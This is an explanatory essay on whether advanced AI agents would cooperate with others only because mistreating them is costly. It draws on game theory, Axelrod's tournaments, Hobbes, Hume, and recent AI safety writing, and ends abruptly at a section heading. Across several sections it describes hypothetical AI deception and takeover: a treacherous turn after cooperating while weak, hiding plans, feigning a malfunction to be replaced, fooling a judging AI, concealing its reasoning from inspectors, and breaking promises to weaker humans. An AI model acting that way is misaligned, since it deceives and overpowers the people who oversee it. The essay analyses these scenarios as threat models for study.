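# Would advanced agents treat others cooperatively because mistreating them is costly?

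## The question and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Instrumental cooperation is cooperation that an agent chooses only because it serves the agent's own goals. For example, a supplier who is indifferent to a customer might still deliver on time to keep their business. Economists and political philosophers have long asked how much of social order could rest on such motives. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, now ask whether a very capable agent would treat others well simply because mistreating them would serve its own goals less well.

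In ordinary life, people who cheat or rob others tend to face retaliation and lose whatever help their victims would have given them. An agent that can foresee this has a reason not to mistreat others, even if it cares about nobody. Writers disagree about how strong this reason is. Some expect far-sighted agents to find mistreatment against their own interests in nearly all circumstances. Others expect capable agents to cooperate only while they have to. A third group thinks the answer depends a good deal on institutions and argues that law could make cooperation the better choice.

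All three are predictions about how agents would behave. Whether a powerful agent ought to treat weaker ones well is a separate question, since someone can be certain that it ought to and still doubt that it would.

The prediction concerns "sufficiently advanced" agents, which here means agents that foresee the consequences of their acts, reason strategically and pursue goals over long periods. To reason strategically, an agent has to work out how others will respond to it, knowing that they are doing the same. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses a similar standard. It defines artificial general intelligence by what a system can do, which includes pursuing high-level goals through complex plans over long time horizons, and leaves aside whether the system is conscious. Salib and Goldstein also regard the requirements for a strategic threat to humanity as fairly modest.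 The system must think strategically, be at least moderately capable of getting things done in the world, and be somewhat misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those of the people it was built to serve. They point out that corporations are already non-human agents that pursue goals.

Caring about others means giving weight to their welfare for its own sake. An agent that cares and an agent that only calculates its own advantage can behave identically for years, as long as cheating brings no advantage. Their behavior diverges when cheating becomes safe or the other party stops being useful. For example, *But why would the AI kill us?* attributes the survival of horses that no longer do economic work to some people liking having them around. A purely instrumental partner would have had no reason to keep them.

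In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that doesn't care about others. It searches for whatever actions will bring about the future it wants, so "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Such an agent lies, cheats and steals whenever that helps it reach this goal. By the same logic, it keeps its promises whenever that helps, so we can't predict its behavior from its lack of scruples alone, without looking at the payoffs.

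An agent without care for others can cooperate with them, exploit them by taking their goods or labour through force or fraud, or ignore them while using resources they need. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* disputes the idea that a strong party always does better to steal than to trade. If trade only swapped fixed objects, the stronger side could simply seize them, but trade also creates new value when one side's abilities meet the other's needs. Ants, for instance, could clean pipes and crevices that people find hard to reach.

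Ignoring others can be as deadly as exploiting them. A builder who pours concrete over an anthill kills the ants without wanting anything from them. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an indifferent AI could harvest energy from the biosphere as well as the sun, provided the biosphere held more energy than it took to extract. Nate Soares, in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, described human deaths in such a case as a "side effect". The argument from costly mistreatment is weaker here than it is against exploitation, because an agent that ignores others is not counting on their help. Only their power to retaliate or obstruct could deter it.

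### A single round

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study the conflict between immediate gain and joint benefit. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

Two players choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's move. To cooperate is to act for joint benefit at some cost to oneself. To defect is to take the larger immediate gain at the other's expense, and ignoring others while using what they need counts as defection in this sense. The standard payoffs are these, with the row player's first in each cell:

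| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does. The same is true for the other player, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have had 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

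The players need not be selfish. The numbers measure how well an outcome serves a player's goals, whatever those goals are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that people who rationally pursue any goals at all can face the same dilemma. Two charities with different causes could face it, for example.

Caring about the other player can change which move is best. Suppose a player values each unit of the other's payoff as much as *w* units of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting 5, so cooperating is better when *w* is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting 1 + *w*, so cooperating is better when *w* is above 1/4. A player with *w* above 2/3 will therefore cooperate in a single round whatever it expects the other to do, but a player with *w* at zero needs some other reason to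 cooperate.

Being able to leave also matters. The Encyclopedia describes an "optional" version of the game in which either player can decline to take part, and both then get a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, say 2. Leaving is then the best reply to a defector, because it yields 2 instead of the 1 from mutual defection, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. This gives potential victims some protection, but only if they can leave, which the ants under the concrete cannot do.

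### Many rounds

Most dealings last more than one round. In a repeated game, the same players keep meeting, so each can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. The political scientist Axelrod (2000) calls the prospect of later rounds the "shadow of the future" and treats it as the basis for cooperation, even among egoists.

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values one unit of payoff next round compared with one unit now. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. The discount factor can also include the probability that there is a next round, because that probability reduces the expected value of future payoffs in the same way. An agent that values payoffs next round as much as payoffs now, but sees only a 40 per cent chance of meeting the other player again, has a discount factor of 0.4.

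Now suppose that each player follows a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Write δ for the discount factor. A player that always cooperates gets 3 every round, and the whole stream is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player that defects now gets 5 at once. From the next round on the other player defects too, and the best the cheat can do is to defect as well and collect 1 each time. That stream is worth

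5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is what a player gains in the round when it cheats. The denominator is the difference between the payoffs from successful cheating and mutual defection. Waiting to cheat later does not help, because the player faces the same comparison whenever it considers defecting.

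At a discount factor of 0.4, steady cooperation is worth 3/0.6 = 5, while defecting now is worth 5 + 0.4/0.6, or about 5.67, so the threat doesn't deter defection. At 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. A player who defects gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round, and those later losses are worth about 1.33 today at a discount factor of 0.4 and 18 at 0.9. The calculation leaves out the player's feelings about its partner, so this cooperation is purely instrumental.

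The threshold of one half depends on these payoffs. If a lone defector got 21 instead of 5, the same formula would give (21 − 3)/(21 − 1) = 0.9, and an agent would have to be much more patient to keep cooperating.

The threshold also applies only to cooperation in every round. Suppose instead that the players take turns getting 5 while the other gets 0, and that both defect permanently if either refuses a turn at 0. The player whose turn it is to get 0 can expect 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on by accepting, or 1 in every round by refusing. Accepting is at least as good as refusing whenever δ is at least 1/4. So when δ is 0.4, players can sustain turn-taking but not steady cooperation. Turn-taking averages 2.5 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation and 1 for permanent defection.

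Under grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is milder, because it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so a defector can win back cooperation by cooperating once. It became famous after winning Axelrod's two computer tournaments, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it finished only fourteenth of fifty in a close replication two decades later.

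Because tit-for-tat is more forgiving than grim trigger, it needs a more patient counterpart to sustain cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That is worth 5/(1 − δ²), and steady cooperation is worth as much only when δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.6, a player would cooperate with grim trigger but exploit tit-for-tat.

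### The folk theorem

The mathematician John Nash noted early on, in comments on a draft of Flood and Dresher's work, that grim trigger is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed length. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a far more general result. If the players in a repeated game are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that they all prefer to an equilibrium of the single round. They do this by threatening to play that equilibrium forever if anyone deviates. The threat is credible because nobody gains by cooperating alone once everyone else has gone back to defecting.

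Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) went further in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Under the folk theorem, if the game repeats without end and the players discount the future little enough, any average payoffs they could produce can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than its reservation value. A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it defends itself as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a player that always defects never gets less.

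In the proof for two players, after any deviation, each player punishes the other by limiting the other's payoff as much as possible for a fixed number of rounds. Both then return to the original pattern. If either player fails to carry out the punishment, it starts over.

With three or more players, a further condition applies, which Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality. Punishing a wrongdoer can leave the punishers worse off, so they need a reward afterwards that the wrongdoer does not share. This is impossible if the players' payoffs are too closely linked. Fudenberg and Maskin construct a game in which all three players always receive the same payoff, and show that some outcomes above everyone's reservation value cannot be achieved, however patient the players are.

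In the prisoner's dilemma, the one-round equilibrium payoff and the reservation value are both 1, so Friedman's simpler threat supports the same outcomes as the later theorem. That theorem matters in games where the injured player can do something worse than stop cooperating.

Other assumptions are easy to miss. The players don't know of any last round. If they did, they might defect in that round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Everyone sees what everyone else has done, whereas real cheats often hide it. In the example, both players can hurt each other equally, but a person and a much stronger agent could not.

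Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that patient players *can* cooperate, not that they will. According to the Encyclopedia, there is an equilibrium for every rate of mutual cooperation from never to always. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) similarly concludes that assuming players are in equilibrium rules out virtually nothing an observer might see players do over a finite stretch of an endlessly repeated game.

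Permanent defection is one of the equilibria, however patient the players are. A player that expects the other to defect in every round, whatever happens, gets 1 per round by defecting and 0 in any round in which it cooperates. It also expects no later reward for cooperating. Two agents with perfect foresight and a discount factor of 0.99 could therefore defect forever, each responding optimally to the other.

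Very unequal arrangements can also be equilibria. Suppose that in every ten rounds, two players both cooperate four times, and in the other six the first defects while the second cooperates. The first player averages 4.2 per round and the second 1.2. If the second player ever defects, both defect from then on and it gets 1 per round. If both players are patient enough, neither gains by breaking the pattern, so the second player keeps cooperating in every round even though it gets nothing in six of every ten.

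## The view that far-sighted agents will find mistreating others too costly

The folk theorem does not determine which equilibrium patient players will reach. Some writers still expect capable agents to cooperate in nearly all situations, because in practice mistreating others so often turns out badly for the agent who does it.

The argument runs in four steps, each of which depends on a further condition:

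1. *Most goals are easier to reach with other agents' help.* For this to matter, the others must have something that the agent can't produce itself or take by force more cheaply.
2. *Others remember how an agent has treated them and respond accordingly.* They must notice the mistreatment, know who did it, and be able to withhold something the agent needs or impose a cost on it.
3. *A capable agent foresees these responses.* It must also value later payoffs enough for them to affect what it does now.
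4. *It therefore cooperates, whatever its goals.* This follows only if the expected losses from mistreating others nearly always exceed the gains, and if harming others isn't itself the goal.

Suppose an agent would gain *G* by cheating, would lose *L* if others found out, and puts the chance of discovery at *p*. If it keeps the gain either way, a purely instrumental agent cheats whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. If the agent would gain 100 by cheating and lose 2,000 in trade if discovered, any chance of discovery above 5 per cent deters it. If it would lose only 150, the chance has to be above two thirds. People who hold this view think the loss is usually very large and the chance of discovery rarely small.

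The forum essay *Morality as Cooperation Part II* makes this argument about AI agents, based on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals want many of the same means, such as money, power, status and computing power. Agents that consistently cooperate with each other get more of these over time, so cooperation should suit almost any goal. But the essay claims only that they gain more *jointly*. When one player defects on a cooperator, the joint payoff falls from 6 to 5 while the defector's own payoff rises from 3 to 5, and an agent that doesn't care about others considers only its own payoff. Instrumental convergence also gives agents a motive to rob each other, since they all want the same things, so others must respond in ways that make robbery the worse option.

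### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

The argument is much older than AI. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes considers a character called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to keep covenants when doing so benefits him and break them when it doesn't. A covenant is an agreement in which at least one party is trusted to do their part later. The Foole's strongest case is a crime that benefits the criminal so much that he no longer has to fear other people's power. An heir who kills the king and takes the throne might be an example.

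Hobbes considers someone whose partner has already kept their side of an agreement, or someone whom a higher power can compel to keep their own. He sets aside promises where neither side has any assurance that the other will keep them, because he considers those void. He then argues that we should judge a choice by what the person could foresee, so a betrayal that pays off by luck was still a bad decision.

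Hobbes also argues that a traitor can foresee trouble. In a state of war, nobody is strong or clever enough to survive without allies, and allies will not knowingly take in someone who "thinks it reason to deceive those that help him". Someone who breaks covenants can stay in a group only while the others misjudge him, and he can't count on that. Hobbes thinks the murderous heir can't reasonably expect to succeed, and that by succeeding he would teach others to do the same.

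This is a good argument against open betrayal but a weaker one against secret betrayal. Hobbes treats breaking a covenant as declaring that one thinks it reasonable to do so, and someone who cheats in secret makes no such declaration. Hobbes can answer that secret cheating is too risky, but that depends on how likely the cheater is to be caught. It might be too risky for a seventeenth-century conspirator but not for an agent much better at judging when it is safe to cheat.

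The reply also depends on the traitor needing allies. Hobbes assumes that people in the state of nature are equal, or close enough that they find out who is stronger only by fighting. An agent that could survive alone would lose much less by being excluded, and the Foole was asking about someone who no longer had to fear others.

Hobbes himself did not expect foresight alone to keep the peace. He thought ambition, greed and anger would lead people to break their promises unless a government could punish them by more than they stood to gain.

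### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, asked whether egoists could come to cooperate without a central authority. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and received fourteen. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. Two programs that cooperated in every round would each score 600 points a game, while two that defected in every round would each score 200.

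Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest program, and it won with an average score of 504. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect before the last few rounds. The eight nice programs took the top eight places, with averages between 472 and 504. The best of the others averaged 401.

JOSS shows how cheating could go wrong. It played tit-for-tat, except that it defected about one time in ten when the other player had just cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, it first did this in round 6. Tit-for-tat retaliated, and the two then took turns defecting. In round 25 JOSS made another unprovoked defection, and from then on both defected in every round. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236. Each could have had 600 if both had always cooperated.

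DOWNING was the entry most like a calculating egoist. It estimated how the other player responded to its moves, then chose whatever would earn it the most points in the long run. It cooperated if the other player seemed responsive and defected if not. It came tenth because it began by assuming that others were unresponsive and so defected in the first two rounds, which provoked many of them. Axelrod found that it would have won by a large margin if it had started with a more optimistic assumption. That supports the idea that a forward-looking egoist does well by cooperating, but only with players that respond to its moves.

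Axelrod received 62 entries from six countries for the second tournament. The entrants had all read his analysis of the first, and they did not know how long the games would last. The rules gave each round a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.997. That is far above the 2/3 needed to sustain cooperation with tit-for-tat, so the rules favored cooperation.

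Tit-for-tat won again, and all but one of the top fifteen programs were nice. Several entrants had tried to exploit forgiving opponents. A program called TESTER defected in the first round, backed down if the other player ever retaliated, and otherwise defected in every other round. It did well against tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament but came twenty-fourth in this one. TESTER came forty-sixth, because it lost more against programs that retaliated than it gained from forgiving ones.

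Axelrod then simulated later generations, in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank according to its score. HARRINGTON, the one program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about two hundred generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those died out, it had fewer to exploit, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct too. This is probably the best evidence in the book that exploitation undermines itself. But the simulation introduced no new programs, and HARRINGTON might have lasted if exploitable ones had kept arriving.

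Axelrod explicitly assumed that the players recognise each other, remember their past dealings and may meet again. They can't leave, change each other's payoffs or eliminate each other. They also know nothing about how the other player has treated third parties, so the tournaments show that cooperation can arise even when victims must do all the punishing themselves. But the rules guarantee that every victim survives and can always retaliate, which is one of the things the larger argument has to establish.

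The tournaments also provide little evidence about foresight. In the simulated generations, cooperative programs spread because they scored well, which required no understanding of why cooperation worked. Axelrod thought foresight could speed up this process, but his account of cooperation did not require it.

### What later work changed

In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit-for-tat), Seale and Colman (2015) questioned how much the program's victories show. They took the scores from the first tournament and divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, whose winners met in a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit-for-tat won only 11 per cent of the time, while two other nice programs won 30 and 25 per cent. When they ranked programs by how many opponents each had outscored, tit-for-tat came last, because it can never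 outscore the player it faces. The case for tit-for-tat in particular therefore depends on the format, but nice programs still won 99.7 per cent of the two-stage tournaments, so the case for not defecting first survived that change.

*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,000 repeats of the second tournament, run with the surviving code from the 1980s. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of them. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won about 31 per cent, so tit-for-tat's original win owed something to chance. With one to four newer strategies added to the original field, tit-for-tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the time, depending on how many were added.

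Errors did more damage to cooperation. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent. Borufsen's program came tenth, and tit-for-tat finished below it. The new winner cooperated 61 per cent of the time, slightly less than average.

They also ran a tournament with 272 strategies, in which the best of Axelrod's original entries came sixteenth. Most of the leading strategies came from machine training rather than human design. These cooperated strongly with each other but appear to have done well partly by exploiting weaker strategies. Axelrod had advised players not to be envious or too clever, but the leaders better fit principles such as "be a little envious" and "it is acceptable to be clever".

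This result complicates both the optimistic and the pessimistic view. The top strategy cooperated in about 76 per cent of its moves, compared with 63 per cent for the field, so its success did not come from general ruthlessness. But the leading strategies cooperated selectively, as DOWNING had. If that carries over to more capable agents, they will have good reason to cooperate with anyone who can punish exploitation, and much less reason to spare those who can't.

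### The argument applied to AI

Some writers expect intelligence itself to lead to cooperation. Waser's *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008) proposed a basis for ethics that would be an "attractor" for intelligent behavior. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move toward from many starting points, so intelligent agents that began with different values would drift toward the same ethics. However, Waser's *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* discusses requiring a machine to have moral emotions that it can't modify, which would be less necessary if the machine reliably found cooperation to be in its interest.

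*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a 2026 forum essay, describes cooperation as the state that complex adaptive systems converge toward and defection as a "pathological exception", like a cancer cell that stops working with the rest of the body. It argues that a superintelligence able to trace the full consequences of defecting would see that it was wrecking systems it depended on, and would therefore cooperate.

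The comparison with cells supports this only weakly, because a body's cells share nearly all their genes and mostly live or die together, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma can gain at each other's expense. The essay also limits its prediction to systems descended from today's language models, which it says are likely to absorb human values from human writing. Systems that do so may treat people well because they care about them, in which case the costs of mistreatment would matter less. The essay does name evidence that would count against its prediction, including experiments in which more intelligent artificial systems defect more against other agents.

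Another forum post, *AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics*, shares the premise that ethics evolved to make cooperation stable, but it doesn't expect cooperation between people and AI systems to last without intervention. It calls for governance that would make such cooperation more advantageous than seeking power alone.

Matthew Barnett (2024) gives a more concrete version of this view in *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion below it. Barnett imagines a paperclip maximiser, an AI with roughly human-level abilities whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. If it turned to theft, fraud or violence, it would risk being locked up or switched off, and then it couldn't make or buy paperclips. If the law let it own property and trade, it could earn money and buy paperclips openly, and Barnett expects it would end up with more of them that way.

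Barnett thinks the same holds for people. Deceptive and hostile strategies "tend to fail to achieve their intended selfish benefits" because societies have evolved to discourage and punish them. If cheats reliably got rich, others would copy them until cheating became normal. Barnett's example is students using ChatGPT to cheat at school, which became common because it works. Barnett expects schools to respond, perhaps by making students work under supervision.

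The example suggests that institutions adapt to new ways of cheating, but that cheaters can benefit until they do. An AI that kept inventing new methods could stay ahead of institutions much of the time. Byrnes, replying to Barnett, also doubted that human honesty is good evidence of how such an AI would behave, since most people never search seriously for ways to cheat that would benefit them.

Barnett accepts that some agents would not cooperate, mainly those whose final goal is to violate norms, such as an AI that wants to steal for the sake of stealing. Property rights would give such an AI no reason to stop. But Barnett considers these agents a small subset of possible ones, and argues that well-chosen rules would give the vast majority no compelling reason to harm people.

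The restriction to human-level ability probably matters more. Barnett expects the first AI agents with long-term plans to be too weak to take over the world, and to depend on people who could modify them or shut them down. Under those conditions, an agent would risk more by stealing than it could expect to gain. The paperclip example doesn't show what the same AI would do once nobody could arrest it or switch it off.

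Barnett argues that in that later period, as human labor matters less, people will be less able to strike back but also less of an obstacle, just as hunter-gatherers almost never obstruct anyone's plans today. This removes a motive for attacking people, but it doesn't protect them from being harmed as a side effect of other plans. Barnett acknowledges that people kill wild animals this way when they clear forests, but replies that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements, and that AI systems might develop norms against harming less capable agents.

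Barnett also concedes that AI systems might extort people, for example by demanding payment for not harming them, but doubts that this would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed. This compares people's outcomes with the no-interaction baseline, which is how well each party would do if the other did not exist. Someone who gains 100 from trading with an AI and then hands over 90 under threat is still 10 above that baseline.

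## The view that capable agents cooperate only while they have to

Better foresight only makes an agent's estimate of the consequences of cheating more accurate, so the agent will also get better at finding the cases where it would gain by cheating. This holds even if, as optimists expect, a far-sighted agent would find that the chance of discovery times the resulting loss nearly always exceeds the gain.

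### Hume's knave and Hume's weaker creatures

In the conclusion of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines a "sensible knave", an intelligent and selfish man who feels no aversion to dishonesty. The knave accepts that honesty is usually the best policy, but he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

The knave is harder to answer than Hobbes's Foole, who gives himself away by breaking covenants openly. The knave keeps nearly all of his agreements, so people go on trusting him, and he steals only when he can do it secretly and without much damage to society. Telling him that society would collapse if everyone cheated is no use because, as Pigden points out in *A ‘Sensible Knave’?*, other people can't follow a bad example they never see.

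Hume admits that such a man would be hard to convince. Most of what Hume offers, such as peace of mind and the pleasure of looking back on one's own good conduct, matters only to people who already value honesty. He also appeals to self-interest, arguing that knaves intend to cheat in moderation but eventually give in to a large temptation and lose everyone's trust for good. Pigden answers that the downfall of overconfident knaves doesn't show that careful ones do badly. Hume's argument depends on knaves having poor self-control, and an agent that reliably stuck to its plans would not fail in this way, although it could still misjudge the odds.

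Pigden also argues, using characters from Jane Austen's novels, that rank protects people from the consequences of treating others badly. A knave who is decent to his equals and superiors can exploit his inferiors without losing the trust of anyone he needs. Austen's characters are fictional, so they can't show how often this works. But they illustrate a gap in the claim that an agent loses its reputation by mistreating others, because some victims' opinions count for much less than others'.

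Secrecy matters less as the victims get weaker. In *Of Justice*, an earlier section of the same book, Hume imagines a species that lives among people and can reason, but is too weak in body and mind ever to make anyone feel its resentment. He thinks humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not apply to them. They could keep their possessions only as long as people let them, with "compassion and kindness the only check" on what people did to them.

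The knave relies on *p* being small. With these creatures *L* is zero, so the stronger side can rob them openly. An agent without compassion would have no reason to hold back, unless it wanted something from the creatures that it couldn't take by force.

Hume is writing here about what justice requires, but he also thinks that people have behaved this way. Europeans' superiority over the peoples they colonised, he says, tempted them to imagine themselves in this position and to abandon justice and even humanity. But he also observes that, although men acting together have had the strength to keep women in subjection in every country, women have commonly managed to break up the men's alliance and win a share of society's rights. Comparing strength can therefore understate the weaker side's leverage, especially when the stronger side is not united.

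Dependence matters as well as strength. Hume argues that beings who could each survive and reproduce without help would have no use for justice. He also thinks that justice has spread as separate societies found it useful to deal with each other. By the same reasoning, its reach could shrink if one side stopped finding those dealings useful, and pessimists fear this would happen with an AI that no longer needs people.

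### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes how an AI's good behavior could mislead the people who built it. In the story, self-driving cars crash less and military robots cause less collateral damage as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox (an isolated environment). It behaves cooperatively, and more so as it gets smarter, so they release it.

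In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and starts reshaping the world to suit its own goals. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* explains this as crossing a threshold. The agent gets more of what it wants by coordinating and trading with others until it is powerful enough to get more by force and to resist attempts to shut it down.

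An AI that cares about people and one that cooperates only while it has to may both pass the same tests. Suppose overseers think the two are equally likely, the caring AI would pass every test, and the calculating one would pass 99 in 100. One pass then raises the probability that their AI cares from 50 per cent to about 50.3. A hundred passes would raise it to about 73 per cent if the calculating AI failed at random, but a more capable AI would presumably fail less often.

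The AI need not have planned the turn from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, so it helps without any deception, and it becomes more helpful as its abilities grow. Then it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is already too strong for anyone to stop, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it may hide the idea until it is strong enough.

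The AI doesn't have to care about its own survival either. Bostrom suggests that it might deliberately malfunction in some reassuring way and let its engineers shut it down, if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals and to trust the successor more. This weakens Barnett's argument that a paperclip maximiser would avoid crime for fear of deactivation, because deactivation is a much smaller loss to an AI that expects another to carry on making paperclips.

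### Two routes to capability

Bostrom describes what an agent that doesn't care about people might do. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes tries to explain why advanced AI would turn out that way. An AI could not run a company for years or invent a new field of science by acting at random. Something has to explain how it finds actions that work, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations are plausible in practice.

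One method is to search for whatever actions will achieve the system's goals. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, works this way, and so does model-based planning, in which a system predicts the results of different actions before choosing one. Byrnes considers these methods ruthless by default, so a system given a rule against lying would only try not to get caught, and a system that has to make someone happy might drug that person by force. Byrnes says researchers who built such systems in the 2010s will recognise this pattern from their own work.

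The other explanation is imitation. Developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do, and the system then does it. Language models begin by learning to predict human writing, and Byrnes believes nearly all their abilities still come from this stage. Most people are not ruthless, so a system that imitates them picks up some of their restraint.

Byrnes expects search to prevail because imitation can take a system only so far beyond what people already know. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Between 30,000 BC and today, people developed science and industry without an outside teacher. To do the same, the models would have to keep learning from their own new ideas, and something would have to determine which ideas they kept. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. Byrnes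 argues that any reliable way of choosing amounts to a goal, and that pursuing this goal over the centuries would dilute what the models had learned from people.

Byrnes doubts that language models could get far beyond human knowledge and expects some other kind of AI to do it. But if language models did, Byrnes thinks they would have to do it by search and would become ruthless as a result.

People are the obvious counterexample, because they plan, pursue goals and have invented sciences, and most still care about others. Byrnes replies that evolution gave people social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI something equivalent. The argument is therefore about what will happen unless someone solves this problem. Byrnes is working on it and thinks a solution probably exists.

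Several commenters on the post were more hopeful. One thought developers could more likely than not preserve an AI's good values by continuing to train its character while it learned. In a later reply below *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that such training works today because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually go on to be honest. If they had always lied after making that promise, the same training would produce a liar. The further an AI moves away from human writing, the less reason there is to expect the training to work. Developers could have a second, unchanging AI judge its behavior instead, but Byrnes expects a powerful learner to find ways to fool the judge. Nobody has built such a system, so the disagreement is hard to settle by argument.

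Another commenter thought that someone who only pretended to care about their friends would do very badly in the long run, because people are good at reading each other and keeping up two stories takes effort. Overseers can also inspect an AI's internal workings and rerun a situation with changes, which people can't do with their friends. Byrnes replies that keeping two stories apart is easy, since people do it whenever they talk about a television character and then about the actor. Byrnes expects inspection to reveal scheming, but fears that developers who trained the AI until the signs disappeared would only teach it to hide its thoughts.

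Byrnes also makes a more general argument, called strategy-stealing. A ruthless agent can notice and copy whatever works for an honest one, so the honest agent should have no advantage. Byrnes acknowledges that this assumes nobody can read the agent's mind. This assumption matters because if others can tell real care from a performance, they can reserve their trust for agents that really care. The commenter thinks people came to care about each other in roughly this way, because they needed allies and those allies kept getting better at spotting fakes.

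A third commenter imagined a world in which most agents recognise the ruthless AIs and refuse to deal with them. The ruthless ones could then do a lot of damage but never gain enough power to take over. Byrnes expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, so there would be no honest coalition of them to exclude the others. He adds that a clever one would behave well whenever that was to its advantage. The commenter still thought that people would probably do badly in such a world in the long run.

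### Whether AI would share human honor

People often keep a promise after the other person has done their part and can no longer help or hurt them. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), attributes this to a limitation of natural selection. The benefits of a good reputation come only in the distant future, and it was easier for evolution to produce people with a general dislike of lying and cheating than people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake. An AI could get the same benefits without a sense of honor, by working out when it needed a good reputation.

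This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence must bring honor with it, but it is less convincing as a forecast. If evolution produced a general dislike of cheating because a simple rule was easier to build than a conditional one, AI training could produce one for the same reason. According to the supplement, training is unlikely to find the same shortcut, and any taste for promise-keeping would probably come out distorted, so that a superintelligence would satisfy it in some strange way that did people no good. But the supplement also says that weaker AIs may keep their deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honorable people.

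The supplement also considers a deal in which people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in exchange for its promise of a large share of the universe's resources. Once the AI is dominant, nobody can punish it for breaking the promise, as in the last round of a repeated game. Even if the AI could bind itself in advance, people could not tell whether it had done so.

The supplement compares those who can't check an AI's promises to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so a buyer who can't tell gains from the deal only if the chance that the car works is above 80 per cent. But sellers who can recognise an ignorant buyer will offer broken cars, and the chance will fall well below that. An AI could similarly be honest with those able to check its promises and lie to everyone else.

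Agents that understand each other well enough can avoid this problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the supplement's authors work, wrote programs that could read each other's code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, even if their code differs. A later program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but it defects against some that would cooperate even if it defected.

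If superintelligent AIs could check each other like this, they could cooperate among themselves and still break their promises to people. The leading strategies in Knight and colleagues' largest tournament seem to have treated weaker strategies in much the same way. So an AI that was very good at cooperating with other AIs might still be no safer for people.

### Whether defecting would ever be safe

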